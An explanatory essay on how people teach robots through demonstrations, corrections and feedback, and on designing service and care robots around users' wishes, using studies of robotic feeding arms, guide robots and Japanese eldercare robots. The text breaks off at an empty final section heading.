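# Humans as teachers of robots: learning from demonstration and feedback, and people-oriented design

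## What it means to teach a robot

Service robots do useful work for people outside manufacturing, in places such as homes, hospitals and shops. Social robots, such as those that tutor children or keep older people company, work largely by interacting with people. Both kinds work in places their designers have never seen, among people whose habits differ from one household or ward to the next, so the designers cannot specify all of the robots' behaviour in advance.

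A robot can acquire behaviour in three main ways. An engineer can program it. The robot can learn by trial and error, which roboticists call reinforcement learning. They mostly run this in simulation, using a computer model of the robot and its physical surroundings. Or a person can teach the robot by showing it what to do, stepping in when it goes wrong, approving or disapproving, choosing between two attempts, or explaining in words. A teacher in this sense is anyone whose demonstrations, corrections, judgements or words change how a robot behaves. This may be the robot's owner, a nurse, or a worker hired to produce examples.

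For a home robot that clears the table after dinner, the state at any moment consists of its joint angles and the positions of plates, glasses and leftovers, which it has to estimate from camera images. An action is its next small movement, such as closing the gripper or shifting the wrist two centimetres to the left. The policy is the rule that picks an action for each state, and is now usually a neural network. A demonstration is a recorded example of a person doing the job or steering the robot through it. A reward is a number that scores what happened, such as one point if the table is empty and nothing is broken, and zero otherwise.

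To write a robot's policy by hand, a programmer has to foresee the cases it will meet. Lozano-Perez (1983), in *Robot Programming*, a survey of the methods then in use, found that most factories avoided this problem by using feeders to deliver every part to a known spot, so the robot needed hardly any sensing. Where robots did have to react to what they sensed, checks on whether a grasp or an insertion had worked made up most of the statements in many programs. A dinner table has no feeders, so the plates are in different places every evening, and one may have a fork under it.

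Reinforcement learning replaces the foresight with search. If π(a|s) is the probability that policy π picks action a in state s, the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest value of

η(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over many attempts, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The policy acts with some randomness, and the algorithm raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. Nobody has to know how to do the task. Somebody does have to write the reward, and the robot has to earn some of it now and then. If every attempt scores zero, the algorithm has nothing to go on.

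### Walking and hammering

This works well for walking. In 2026, the newsletter Understanding AI described how the humanoid-robot company Figure built a virtual copy of its Figure 02 robot and let it try to walk millions of times. The physical robot then walked using the resulting policy. The robotics company Skild trained a policy for the equivalent of 1,000 years in simulation, and it kept a four-legged robot moving even after engineers sawed its legs in half. Nearly every company that builds humanoids now teaches them to walk this way.

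Part of the reason is probably that clumsy attempts at walking differ in useful ways. If one virtual robot falls at once and another staggers half a metre first, a score for distance ranks the second higher. Failed attempts at clearing a table are much harder to rank this way. An arm that moves at random will almost never grip a plate, lift it and set it down by the sink, so a reward for the finished job stays at zero attempt after attempt. Engineers can use reward shaping, which gives a few points for touching the plate, more for gripping it and still more for lifting it. This takes a lot of labour, and the points system designed for plates is of little use for cutlery.

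Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, measured how much a few human examples help a robot learn. They simulated a five-fingered hand that could move in 24 independent ways and had to pick up a hammer and drive a nail into a board. The nail's position varied, and an attempt succeeded only if the whole nail went in. With a reward for success alone, the hand never learned the task, because random movement never produced a success. With a reward the researchers had shaped manually, it reached a 90 per cent success rate after 50 hours. With 25 human demonstrations and the success-only reward, it reached the same rate in 6.1 hours. The demonstrators had hammered in virtual reality, wearing a headset and a glove that recorded their finger movements.

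Those hours are simulated robot time. Each round of learning consisted of 200 two-second attempts, so 50 hours is nearly 90,000 attempts and 6.1 hours is 11,000. Neither figure includes the time of the person in the glove or the time spent shaping the reward, which the researchers found laborious. The slower run had no demonstrations but did have a shaped reward. Without either, the robot never learned the task, compared with about six hours with demonstrations alone. The gain also varied by task. For opening a door, demonstrations cut the time from about 16 hours to just under 5.

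The six-hour run combined teaching with trial and error. Rajeswaran and colleagues first trained the policy to copy the demonstrators' actions, a method called behaviour cloning. The resulting policy could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it near the nail. It then improved through trial and error, while the demonstrations continued to influence it by an amount that the algorithm scaled down by 5 per cent every round. By round 55, when the hand reached its target, the scaling factor had fallen to about 6 per cent of its initial value. The demonstrations got the hand to the point where it sometimes succeeded, and from there it could learn mainly from the reward.

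Demonstrations also improved how the hand moved. Without them, it held the hammer in odd ways. In a companion task, carrying a ball to a target, policies trained on demonstrations worked better when the researchers changed the object's size and weight. Rajeswaran and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of turning a person's feel for a task into a formula. Understanding AI adds a second, compatible explanation, that the simulator modeled friction imperfectly and so allowed a grip that would probably fail on a real hammer.

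Trial and error can still teach robots to handle objects. *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that physical robot hands learned without demonstrations to flip a box in 4.1 hours, turn a valve in 7.4 and open a door in 15.6, and succeeded every time by the end. That is quick for a laboratory, but in a home it would mean most of a day of failed attempts to open one door, and a robot learning to handle plates this way would break some of them.

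Training a robot in simulation avoids broken plates, but the simulated physics has to be right. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI recently bet that variety could make up for errors in the simulator. They had software generate 5,704 hours of robot movement across 94,200 virtual scenes, and a robot trained on it could put a real apple on a real plate. They say cloth, rope, food and tight-fitting parts remain an open challenge, which is a problem for the table-clearing robot because it has to handle napkins and leftovers as well as plates. Most of the experts who spoke to Understanding AI doubted that simulation alone would be enough.

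### From guided arms to ordinary teachers

Showing a robot what to do is older than any of these algorithms. In 1983 Lozano-Perez described it as the earliest and most widespread way of programming industrial arms. A worker moved the arm by hand to each position, and the machine stored the joint angles along with signals such as "close the gripper", then replayed the sequence. Anyone on the factory floor could do this, whereas writing a program required an expert. But the arm could only repeat the recording, which contained no loops or conditions and made no use of sensors. That was good enough for spot welding and painting, but it would not work at a dinner table, where the gripper would miss a plate that was two centimetres out of place.

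Research on programming by demonstration, which took off in manufacturing at the start of the 1980s, aimed to have robots do more than replay a recorded movement. *Robot Programming by Demonstration* (Billard, Calinon and colleagues, 2008) describes how the methods developed. Early systems divided a recorded movement into subgoals and turned these into if-then rules built from symbols such as "close-to" and "grasp-object", and a programmer had to define in numbers what counted as close. Later systems compared several demonstrations of the same task and looked for what stayed constant. A robot shown a chess move from different starting positions of the hand could work out that only the motion near the pieces mattered. Similarly, a robot that has watched five people clear the table might find that the order of the plates varies but the glasses are always carried upright.

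According to Billard and colleagues, the field hoped that robots would learn faster from teaching than by trial and error, and that lay people would be able to teach them. In 2008, Billard and colleagues thought both might happen very soon.

By the mid-1990s, service-robot researchers already wanted lay people to be able to teach robots. In *Teaching and understanding intelligent service robots*, Dillmann, Kaiser and colleagues assumed that users would know little about robots or computers. A user would show the robot a task, and the system would turn the recording into a reusable sequence of skills, such as approaching a door, passing through it and docking. The robot would describe what it was doing in terms the user could follow, such as "through door" for a simultaneous drop in measured distance on the left and right. Dillmann and colleagues also warned that a human teacher cannot be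 expected to show the best way to do a task, so the robot has to adapt what it has seen. Much of the later research on teaching robots deals with some version of this problem.

*Robot Learning from Human Teachers* (Chernova and Thomaz, 2014) is a book centred on ordinary people as teachers. Chernova and Thomaz explain that a button marked "Clean" is enough for a robot vacuum cleaner, because nearly all floors are flat. A robot that tidies kitchens needs more than a button, because each household has its own places for things and its own rules, such as never putting the red-handled knife in the dishwasher. Manufacturers cannot know these household rules, and the person who does know them has limited patience, gives inconsistent signals and probably cannot program. Chernova and Thomaz point out that standard machine learning was not designed for such a teacher. They also saw a gap in their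 own field, where researchers typically collected all the demonstrations before running the learning algorithm, whereas a parent teaching a child watches what the child has understood and adjusts.

### Learning during the interaction

Eleven years later, Baraka, Idrees and 17 colleagues took up that gap in a position paper, *Human-Interactive Robot Learning* (2025). They define human-interactive robot learning by four conditions. At least one robot must interact with at least one human, and the robot's performance on some task must improve over time because of that interaction. The human must act or communicate in ways that influence the robot's behaviour, and the robot must do so in ways that influence the human's input.

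The fourth condition narrows the definition most. A kitchen robot that asks for a demonstration when it encounters an unfamiliar tool satisfies it, and so does a robotic wheelchair that changes how it steers as its user reacts. The hammering hand does not, because all 25 demonstrations were complete before learning began and nothing the hand did could prompt another. A robot that talks to people while running a ready-made program for recognising moods also falls outside the definition, but it would qualify if the program were still learning from how people respond to what the robot does.

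Baraka and colleagues wrote the paper partly to warn against an approach in which "humans demonstrate and robots learn in isolation." In this approach, companies and laboratories gather huge datasets, train one general-purpose model on them, and hope that it will work in any home. Their first objection is the amount of data required. Language models train on trillions of examples, and a robot recording 30 frames a second would need more than 1,000 years to collect that many. They also argue that data from real interactions is messier than current algorithms are designed for, because people make mistakes and contradict one another, and that a robot in a home may lack the computing power or network connection that large-scale training requires.

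The figure of 1,000 years applies to a single robot, and a thousand robots could do the same in one year. Baraka and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the first generation of robots must learn without such a fleet. Current datasets support their argument. According to Understanding AI, the largest openly available dataset of robots performing tasks contains 3,500 hours, about five months of continuous recording. A stronger reason for interactive teaching would hold however much data there was. A model trained on a million kitchens may handle knives very well and still have no information about the one with the red handle in a particular home. Large datasets and teaching at home seem more like stages of one process than rivals, and Baraka and colleagues leave room for large models.

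The paper sorts what a teacher can give a robot into demonstrations, corrections, evaluations and rankings. A teacher can use language to convey any of these. One way to correct a robot is a takeover, in which a person assumes control while the robot is running to prevent or repair a mistake. The simplest evaluation is approval or disapproval, and the smallest ranking is a choice between two attempts.

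| Signal | Example at the dinner table | What it tells the robot | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The teacher steers the arm through stacking the plates | A workable action for each situation that came up | What to do in situations the teacher never showed |
| Takeover | The teacher seizes the controls as a glass begins to tip | That the robot was heading for a mistake, and how to get out of it | How the rest of the task should go |
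| Approval or disapproval | The teacher says "no" after the robot drops a fork | Whether what it just did was good or bad | What would have been better |
| Comparison | The teacher picks the better of two ways of loading the tray | Which of the two is preferable | Whether either of them is any good |
| Words | "Leave the wine glasses until last" | A goal, rule or reason that can cover many situations | Which objects and movements the words refer to |

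## Why start from people instead of full automation

Teaching a robot takes a person's time and attention. Full automation, in which a machine does a whole task without human involvement, is appealing partly because it would require neither. A designer aiming for full automation picks a task, automates as much of it as the technology allows, and leaves the rest to people. In people-oriented design, the designer starts from the problem people have and what they want to keep doing, and fits the robot's share of the work to that.

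One reason to start from people is that aiming for full automation leaves them with whatever tasks the machine cannot do. Suppose a factory robot can insert screws but cannot tighten them. A person then spends the shift tightening screws, a monotonous job that exists because the engineers could not automate it, not because anyone thought it would be good work for a person. Once the machine and the staffing are built around that split, changing it is very hard, so designers need to decide who does what before they build the robot.

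Work scientists, who study how jobs affect the people doing them, look at a service robot from three design perspectives. The organisational perspective covers who gives the orders, who gets which job and what the customer expects. The task perspective covers which steps the robot, the worker and the client should each perform. The technical perspective covers the hardware and software that would make this division possible. Decisions in one area affect the others. For instance, if a carer is to add new tasks to a home robot without calling in a programmer, the robot needs some means of being taught. Projects that begin with automation make the technical decisions first, and these tend to determine the organisation of work and the division of tasks.

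This matters more in services than in manufacturing, because in a service people pay for the activity itself. If feeding a disabled person consists only of moving food from plate to mouth, a machine that does so reliably can replace the carer. But a carer may also notice that the person's cough sounds worse than it did yesterday. A specification of the feeding task is unlikely to mention coughs, so a robot could meet it perfectly and still leave the person worse off.

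### What automation leaves people to do

Industrial plants had this problem long before homes did. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined process plants and flight decks where computers handled normal operation and a human operator stood by. Designers often considered the operator unreliable and wanted to eliminate the role, but they left the operator every job they could not work out how to automate. Bainbridge called these leftover jobs "an arbitrary collection of tasks."

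Automation usually left people to watch the machine and take over when it failed, and it makes them worse at both. Manual skill fades without practice, so an expert who has spent years monitoring becomes a beginner again, and has to take over when the process is behaving abnormally and needs more skill than usual. Experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can detect faults instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

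Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training. Households are unlikely to get any training, and someone minding a robot that drops a plate once a month will probably be looking elsewhere when it happens. The comparison has limits, since a table-clearing robot can usually just stop, unlike an aircraft in flight, and Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. A robot holding a fork in front of someone's face falls somewhere between the aircraft and the table-clearing robot.

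A common remedy is to give robots and people the work each does best. The robot gets the strenuous work, the night shift and the tasks an ill or elderly person can no longer manage, and people keep the work that varies too much to standardise. Bainbridge thought this was not enough, because a designer cannot work out from a list of strengths how person and machine should work together, or how to keep the person skilled and motivated.

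### Levels of automation and a second dimension

Engineers usually treat the division of labour as a matter of degree. The best-known scale is the one Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978, which has ten levels. Six of them are enough to show the idea:

| Level | What the computer does | A feeding robot at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance | The diner steers every movement of the arm |
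| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen marks one piece of broccoli as the next bite |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The arm skewers the broccoli once the diner presses "yes" |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The arm moves after five seconds unless the diner presses "stop" |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | The arm brings a bite and the screen shows what it is |
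| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The arm feeds at its own pace, whatever the diner does |

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, refined the scale of automation levels by dividing a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level. For example, a feeding robot might locate and skewer the food by itself but let the diner choose the bite. Parasuraman and colleagues also argued that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it, and proposed judging a design mainly by its effects on people, including their workload, grasp of the situation, complacency and skills.

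In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) objects that all such scales put human control and automation at opposite ends of one line, so that more of one must mean less of the other. He gives each its own axis. Playing the piano involves high human control and little automation, which pianists want because the satisfaction lies in the playing. An airbag involves high automation and little human control, because no driver could react in time. For complex tasks that engineers do not yet understand well, he recommends aiming for high levels of both. His examples include surgical robots, which let surgeons make more precise cuts in organs that are hard to reach.

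Too much automation or too much human control can be dangerous. Boeing's 737 MAX had an automatic control system that relied on a single sensor. The designers believed this system could not fail, so the manual did not mention it and pilots were not trained to override it. Some cars limit human control with a breath test that stops a drunk driver from starting the engine. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), a recent overview of the field, keeps this two-axis scheme and stresses that the right combination depends on context, such as how fast the system has to act and where people need to learn.

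Shneiderman is a little unfair to Parasuraman and colleagues when he treats full automation as the goal of their model, which they offered as a way to decide which functions to automate and how far. His own scheme, in which control and automation can both be high, doesn't apply to a single decision, because a diner can't choose the next bite if the robot chooses it. Both can be high only across a task with many decisions, where the person keeps the ones they care about and the machine handles the rest. A designer still has to find out which decisions the person wants to keep.

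### One meal, designed two ways

Robots that help people with limited arm movement to eat are a good case for comparing the two approaches, because researchers at the University of Washington have tried both.

If engineers start from the task of getting food from the plate to the mouth, they automate finding the food, skewering it and delivering it. *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm with such a mode. The diner names a food or lets the robot pick one at random. A camera on the arm's wrist locates it, software selects an angle for the fork, and the arm skewers the piece. Once the camera detects an open mouth, the arm approaches, waits for a fixed time and withdraws. The obvious measures of success are the share of bites that arrive and the time each one takes. The diner's remaining job is to open their mouth and watch for trouble,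 while a carer still cuts the food, sets up the arm and cleans up afterwards.

To find out whether people would choose this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues invited ten people with mobility impairments, aged 28 to 57, to try different versions. In a low-autonomy mode, the diner also chose between a vertical and a tilted fork, picked one of two ways of bringing the food to the mouth, and signaled the robot to approach. In three partly autonomous modes, the robot took over one of these choices. The researchers made some of the partly autonomous trials go wrong on purpose to see how much error people would tolerate.

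Participants agreed that the low-autonomy mode took more effort than full autonomy, which they had tried earlier in the study. Yet their ratings showed no statistically significant preference between low and partial autonomy. Neither did the ratings of eight more people who watched the trials on video. On average, the participants said they could accept the robot failing to pick up food about 30 per cent of the time and failing to deliver it properly about 25 per cent of the time. None of them noticed when the robot was made to approach five seconds late.

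Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that more autonomy is not always better, but these results only weakly support this. With ten people, a study can detect only large differences, so it may have missed a real preference for autonomy. The low-autonomy mode was also far from manual, since the robot still planned and made every movement. One participant, who had access to a similar arm without autonomous features, said that using it to eat a single bite of fruit would take about 45 minutes, while trials in the study took a minute and a half on average.

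The participants' comments are more informative than the ratings. One person with quadriplegia wanted to give a single command and have the robot decide everything except the speed, but the researchers had set the speed in every trial. The low-autonomy mode let this person choose the fork angle, which mattered mainly for the software, but not the speed. People eating alone preferred to instruct the robot by voice, while those eating with their carer rated on-screen buttons higher because spoken commands could interrupt the conversation.

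*Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that started from people. Two men with quadriplegia joined the project as community researchers and co-authored the paper. For a long time, one of them had let only his mother feed him, and was so uncomfortable with anyone else doing it that he would rather not eat. With a robot, he said, "it would be me feeding me," which is a different problem from transporting food. He and the engineers listed what can go wrong at a meal. The diner may cough, get pulled into a conversation, take half a bite or no longer want it, or the food may fall off the fork. He observed that diners could deal with many of these situations themselves if the system gave them enough control.

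The feeding robot leaves decisions about the meal to the diner. The diner taps a piece of food in the camera image on a phone or tablet, and the software proposes three outlines of it to choose from. The arm skewers the piece and then waits until the diner calls for it. Diners who want less involvement can have the robot go on to the next step automatically. They can also pause the arm at any time, choose its next action, or steer it directly. They can change where the arm waits, how fast it moves near the face, and how far from the mouth it stops. Storing a new waiting position is a very simple form of teaching, much like guiding an industrial arm in the 1980s.

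Nanavati and colleagues also measured success differently. They counted bites and asked diners to compare the robot with being fed by a carer. Five people with motor impairments and the second community researcher each ate a meal with it in a cafeteria, an office or a conference room. The robot picked up food on 65 to 88 per cent of its attempts, depending on the diner. A typical bite took one to two and a half minutes, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities. Across the six meals, diners resolved 47 mishaps themselves through the app and the researchers stepped in 24 times, including ten times during one meal. Even so, the diners rated the robot above their carers for control and independence. Their usability grades ranged from A+ to F, and the F came from a man who can already partly feed himself with his own technique.

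The second community researcher then used the robot at home for five days. In six of the ten meals he ate with it, the robot delivered at least 80 per cent of the bites without his help. When bad lighting confused the face detector, he did not want the fork coming near his eyes, so he steered the arm himself. He then worked out a waiting position from which only one joint had to rotate to bring the fork to his mouth, which reduced the steering to one button press, something the engineers had not anticipated. But when they showed him the robot's model of the obstacles around him and discussed how he might adjust it, he told them to "totally automate that." No single overall setting between "manual" and "autonomous" would have met both wishes.

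He had hoped to eat while watching television, while sharing dinner with a carer, and while a carer did other work, and he managed all three. He also wanted to eat while working but could not, partly because he had to watch the robot. This is the monitoring problem Bainbridge described, in a home setting. He still needed other people's help. An occupational therapist judged that he had gone from complete dependence at meals to needing someone on standby. The researchers cut up the food and set up the arm, and he thought carers who found this too slow would reasonably offer to feed him instead.

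The carer's time is therefore part of the design problem. Bhattacharjee, Cabrera and colleagues (2019) reached a similar view in *A Community-Centered Design Framework for Robot-Assisted Feeding Systems*, after studying five potential users and five carers in an assisted-living community and interviewing fifteen experts. They describe feeding as a relational service that involves a whole community, which counting successful bites would not measure.

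### Designing a guide with blind people

The feeding project is an example of participatory design, in which designers and future users develop a system together. Azenkot, Feng and Cakmak (2016), in *Enabling Building Service Robots to Guide Blind People*, used the method before there was a working system to improve. They studied how a robot that already does other jobs in an office building or shopping centre could also guide blind visitors. The team consisted of three designers, two of whom had impaired vision, and five blind or low-vision people with no background in design. After individual interviews, the team planned an encounter with the robot from the building's entrance to the destination. Each of the five then walked a route with a sighted person, explaining what a good guide does, and tried the same with a robot that a designer steered by joystick.

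The designers had expected to specify a robot that the visitor holds on to, but the team added a mode in which the robot walks alongside without contact and another in which it only gives directions. A designer also suggested that the robot look for people with canes and offer them help. The others rejected this because some people with low vision carry no cane, and those who do may not want help. They preferred to summon the robot by phone and wanted it to ask whether they would take the stairs or the lift. Sighted helpers tend to assume the lift, which one member found demeaning.

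For this team, people could be in control without doing everything themselves. One of the blind designers said that having a robot fetch her a snack would not take away her independence if she had asked for it, but that it would be different if the robot brought one without being asked. Her example fits Shneiderman's combination of high human control and high automation, because the robot does all the fetching and she decides whether it happens.

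Azenkot and colleagues produced a specification, which is not evidence that people would find their way better with such a robot. None of the five had a guide dog, and the building robots of the time could not climb stairs, though the team wanted stairs as an option.

### Care robots in Japan

Evidence on a larger scale comes from Japan, where the government and companies attributed the shortage of care workers partly to back pain and invested in lifting robots. In *Relatives and Robots*, an interview published by AAGE, an association of anthropologists who study ageing, the anthropologist James Wright describes the seven months he spent in one care home. He watched how staff worked before any robots came, while they tried out three of them, and after the robots had left. The three were the lifting robot Hug, the seal-shaped Paro and the humanoid Pepper.

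Wright found many carers reluctant to use lifting machines. The engineers were right that lifting residents by hand hurts carers' backs, but it was also an occasion for touch and jokes, which gave carer and resident peace of mind. Asian Robotics Review's *Are Eldercare Robots Ineffective?* quotes the observation that the robots "themselves required care". Staff also had to move, clean and start them, explain them to residents repeatedly, watch them in use and put them away. Costs rose, and some of the carers' work became less skilled. Wright says the home's attempts to introduce the robots failed.

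He also reports in MIT Technology Review (2023) that only about 10 per cent of more than 9,000 Japanese care institutions surveyed in 2019 had introduced any care robot. In a 2021 study of 444 people who provided care at home, 2 per cent had experience with one. Those figures are several years old, and low uptake could reflect price as much as poor design. A technology developer told Asia Times (2026) that families and carers often welcome efficiency, "but not at the cost of losing the human touch."

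Other research is more favourable. *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, from Stanford's Asia-Pacific research centre (APARC), reports on a study of nursing homes that had brought in robots to relieve staff and monitor residents. The robots eased staff shortages, and the homes could organise work more flexibly, for instance by giving more tasks to non-regular employees.

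The two findings are compatible. Wright saw one home in great detail, including the daily nuisance of machines that someone had to fetch and supervise. A study of many homes can show whether robots help overall, and a monitoring device probably demands less of staff than a humanoid does. Neither found robots taking the place of carers. A home that buys robots in order to employ fewer people is therefore likely to be disappointed, and anyone evaluating such a robot should count the work it creates as well as the work it does. (The same goes for schools, where one classroom robot left its teacher's workload no lower.)

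### Objections

Many people want a chore done without having to teach a robot to do it. The diner who wished to give one command was asking for something close to full automation, and plenty of people presumably feel the same way about dirty dishes. A dishwasher is better suited to washing plates than a robot at the sink would be, and its owner only has to load it and press a button.

People-oriented design allows full automation where people ask for it. If every outcome counted as people-oriented, though, the idea would rule nothing out. It does rule something out if designers commit to finding out what people want to keep doing themselves and to judging the robot by how those people fare. By that standard, a robot that lifts safely can still fail because carers leave it in the cupboard. Asking people also reveals wishes that a designer would not guess. The man who used the feeding robot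 at home enjoyed it at dinner, when he was eating for pleasure, and much less at breakfast, when he felt he should be working. The same person may want to feed himself in the evening and just have the job done in the morning.

A more practical complaint is that participation is slow and reaches few people. The first community researcher on the feeding robot met the engineers in 2018 and joined the project in 2021. He died a few months before the planned trial in his home, and the results appeared in 2025. Participants are also often unusual. Two of the five non-designers who worked with Azenkot and colleagues were specialists in assistive technology.

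Groups this small cannot establish how common a wish is, but even one person may be enough to show that a design rests on a mistake. Two members of the guide-robot team had low vision and used no cane, so a robot that looks for canes would miss people like them. Adjustable settings also help, because they let people who were never in the workshop decide for themselves. However, they do not settle disagreements between people who share a robot, and they are useful only to people with the time and patience to adjust them.

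Involving users in design is harder when the robot learns. Astrid Weiss and Katta Spiel, who study human-robot interaction, name the unpredictability of machine learning as one of the specific difficulties of participatory design in their field. Users can judge any machine properly only once it exists, and by then engineers have settled most of the design. With a learning robot, even that judgement may not last, because behaviour that people approved of in a workshop might be rather different six months later. Workshop participants may also not be judging the robot's own behaviour at all. In the sessions run by Azenkot and colleagues, a designer operated the guide robot and decided how it moved and what it said.

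One response is to keep people participating after the robot has moved in, which is more or less what they do when they teach it at home. Another is to limit what the robot may learn. The feeding robot of Nanavati and colleagues learns from experience only which of seven skewering motions suits each kind of food. The waiting position and the distance from the mouth stay as the diner set them. Whatever the robot has learned, its arm stops if it meets a force above one newton, roughly the weight of a small apple, as the fork approaches the face. This gives up some possible improvement in exchange for behaviour that people can rely on, which seems worthwhile for a machine that puts a fork in someone's mouth.

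The most serious objection to designing robots around human help is that the need for it may be temporary. Computers now largely control lifts, and Shneiderman himself expects other tasks to be automated too as their conditions become more standardised. People who correct a robot now may be giving it the examples it needs to work without correction later.

Shneiderman cites the roboticist Robin Murphy's rule that robots in the field always fall short of the autonomy their builders intended and then lack good ways of coordinating with the people who have to cope. If this rule holds, a robot designed for full automation will spend much of its life depending on people its designers didn't plan for, whether they are in the room or operating it remotely. Bainbridge worried most about the last stretch before full automation, because failures are then so rare that nobody is ready for them.

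Whether a better robot should take over a person's task depends on why the person is doing it. The man at home steered the fork to make up for a fault: the face detector failed in that light. A better detector should take over that job. But he also chose which piece of pizza to eat next and when to eat it, and even a robot that worked perfectly would have to leave those choices to him if he is to be the one feeding himself.

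## How demonstrations are recorded, and by whom

An ideal recording for teaching a robot to clear a table would capture, many times a second, the picture from the robot's own cameras, the angle of every joint, the force in its fingers and its next movement. People make recordings in four main ways. They guide the robot's arm by hand, steer it from a distance, do the task with a device that resembles the robot's hand, or film themselves doing it with their own hands. The less a method relies on the robot, the cheaper the recording is and the less it matches what the robot will sense and do.

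### Guiding the arm by hand

A person can teach a robot arm by moving it by hand, as factory workers did with the arms of the 1980s. Motors hold up the arm's weight so that the person can push it, and sensors in the joints record the angles. The robot itself makes the movement, so it can reach every position in the recording. The teacher needs hardly any training but must have access to the robot.

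The camera images suffer most, because they show the teacher's arms, which won't be there when the robot works alone. One solution is to record the images while the robot replays the movement, provided someone first puts the plates back where they were. Force readings are also unreliable, because the sensors measure the teacher's push together with the plate's resistance.

Moving the robot by hand also stops working once it has many joints. The product page for 1X's *NEO*, a humanoid home robot, lists seven independent movements for each arm and 22 for each hand. One person can't bend all those fingers around a glass while pushing the other arm towards a tray.

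### Steering from a distance

In teleoperation, the person works a set of controls instead of holding the arm. Some operators wear a virtual-reality headset and hold a controller in each hand, while others move a second, lighter pair of arms whose movements the robot copies. Potter (2026) explains in *How to Train Your Robot* that the recording combines the robot's state at each moment with pictures from cameras that are often mounted on the robot. The operator does not appear in the pictures, and the robot can make the recorded movements.

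The main drawback is expense, because every hour of data takes up a robot and a person. Operators often cannot feel what the robot is touching, so Potter expects weaker data on delicate finger work. As he understands it, only a fraction of what operators record is useful for training. Accidents also happen when operators forget that the robot is copying them and move in a way it cannot handle.

Steering a robot through a task is also slow. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech overview of NEO, describes an early press trial in which a person in a headset controlled all of the robot's movements. The robot took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one garment, and it nearly fell while closing the dishwasher.

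People who aren't engineers can operate the robots. In 2023, 1X's *Data Collection for Embodied Learning and Smart Behavior* listed behaviours that the company's operations team had taught its robots without help. But operating a robot takes practice. Fernando Flores, whose job is to pour coffee through a pair of robot arms, told the Los Angeles Times that the work becomes second nature after a while, though he still often spills.

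### Gloves and hand-held grippers

A person can record demonstrations without a robot by using a hand-held gripper. It is a copy of the robot's gripper with a camera fixed where the robot's wrist camera would be, and software works out from the video how the gripper moved. The person can feel the weight of a plate through the handle and can take the device into any kitchen.

A sensor glove records how the fingers bend. The demonstrators in the hammering experiment wore one but had no real hammer to feel. According to Understanding AI, companies now hire people to do everyday tasks while wearing gloves or exoskeletons, which are body-worn frames that force the wearer to move more like a robot.

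These devices record little besides what the hand does. A person can reach around an open cupboard door in a way that the robot's arm cannot follow, and the recording will not show this. The devices also don't capture the view from the robot's head, and they measure force only if they have pressure sensors. The person using one mostly needs everyday skills, like those used to clear a table, and some patience with the device's two stiff fingers.

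### Filming from the person's own viewpoint

Filming is cheaper still. The Los Angeles Times reports that the industry began with people strapping iPhones to their foreheads while cooking and cleaning. Others now wear smart glasses while sorting plastic plates by hand. A camera near the eyes records roughly what a humanoid would see, and the person only has to do tasks they already know.

Head-camera video shows a hand closing around a glass, but the newspaper notes that it misses the exact torque, force and grip that a robot hand needs. Fingers also disappear behind the objects they hold. Because a person did the task, the recording contains no robot actions, so software has to estimate them.

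1X has tried to avoid this problem with a model introduced in January 2026 and trained on large amounts of internet video. According to SMARTmania, the model generates a short video of the requested task being done, then converts the video into movements. In 1X's demonstrations, NEO irons a shirt and scrubs a plate this way, and the company claims the robot can handle tasks that nobody has shown it. It still has trouble with pouring, and five seconds of movement take twelve seconds to compute.

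### The correspondence problem

Human and robot bodies cannot make the same movements, so a person or a program has to translate the teacher's movements into ones the robot can make. Roboticists call this the correspondence problem. It hardly arises when the teacher guides the robot's own arm, and it is most severe when the robot learns from video of a person.

For a robot hand with fingers, one common approach is to match fingertips. Let pᵢ be the position of the teacher's fingertip i, measured from the palm, and let fᵢ(q) be the position of the robot's fingertip i when its joints are at the angles q. The software looks for the angles that minimise

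Σᵢ ‖ fᵢ(q) − s·pᵢ ‖²

which is the sum of the squared distances between the robot's fingertips and the teacher's. The factor s scales the teacher's hand to the size of the robot's, and the joints have to stay within their limits.

Suppose the robot's hand is 20 per cent larger than the teacher's, so that s = 1.2, and the teacher picks up a glass 7 centimetres wide. The formula scales the 7-centimetre gap between the teacher's thumb and finger to 8.4 centimetres, which is wider than the glass, so the robot fails to grip it. Engineers can instead match the gap between thumb and finger, which corrects the grasp but may twist the rest of the hand. With either method, they have to decide which features of the movement matter. The formula also leaves out force.

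A simpler robot hand can reproduce less of what the teacher's hand does. If the robot has a two-fingered gripper, everything the teacher's fingers do is reduced to one number, the width of the opening. The gripper cannot copy a teacher who turns a fork around between their fingers before putting it in the drawer. It would have to put the fork down and pick it up again.

Robot arms raise a similar difficulty because a hand controller reports only six numbers, three for position and three for orientation. An arm with seven joints can usually match all six with its elbow in many different places, so the software has to choose where the elbow goes, and the arm may hit a nearby object such as a water jug.

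When companies pay for teleoperation, they are paying partly for a person who solves the correspondence problem, that of matching human movements to a robot's body, as they go. If a jug the robot is holding wobbles, the operator sees it and adjusts. When software converts a film of a person into robot movements months later, no one is watching, and a mistake can go straight into the training data.

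### The people who do the recording

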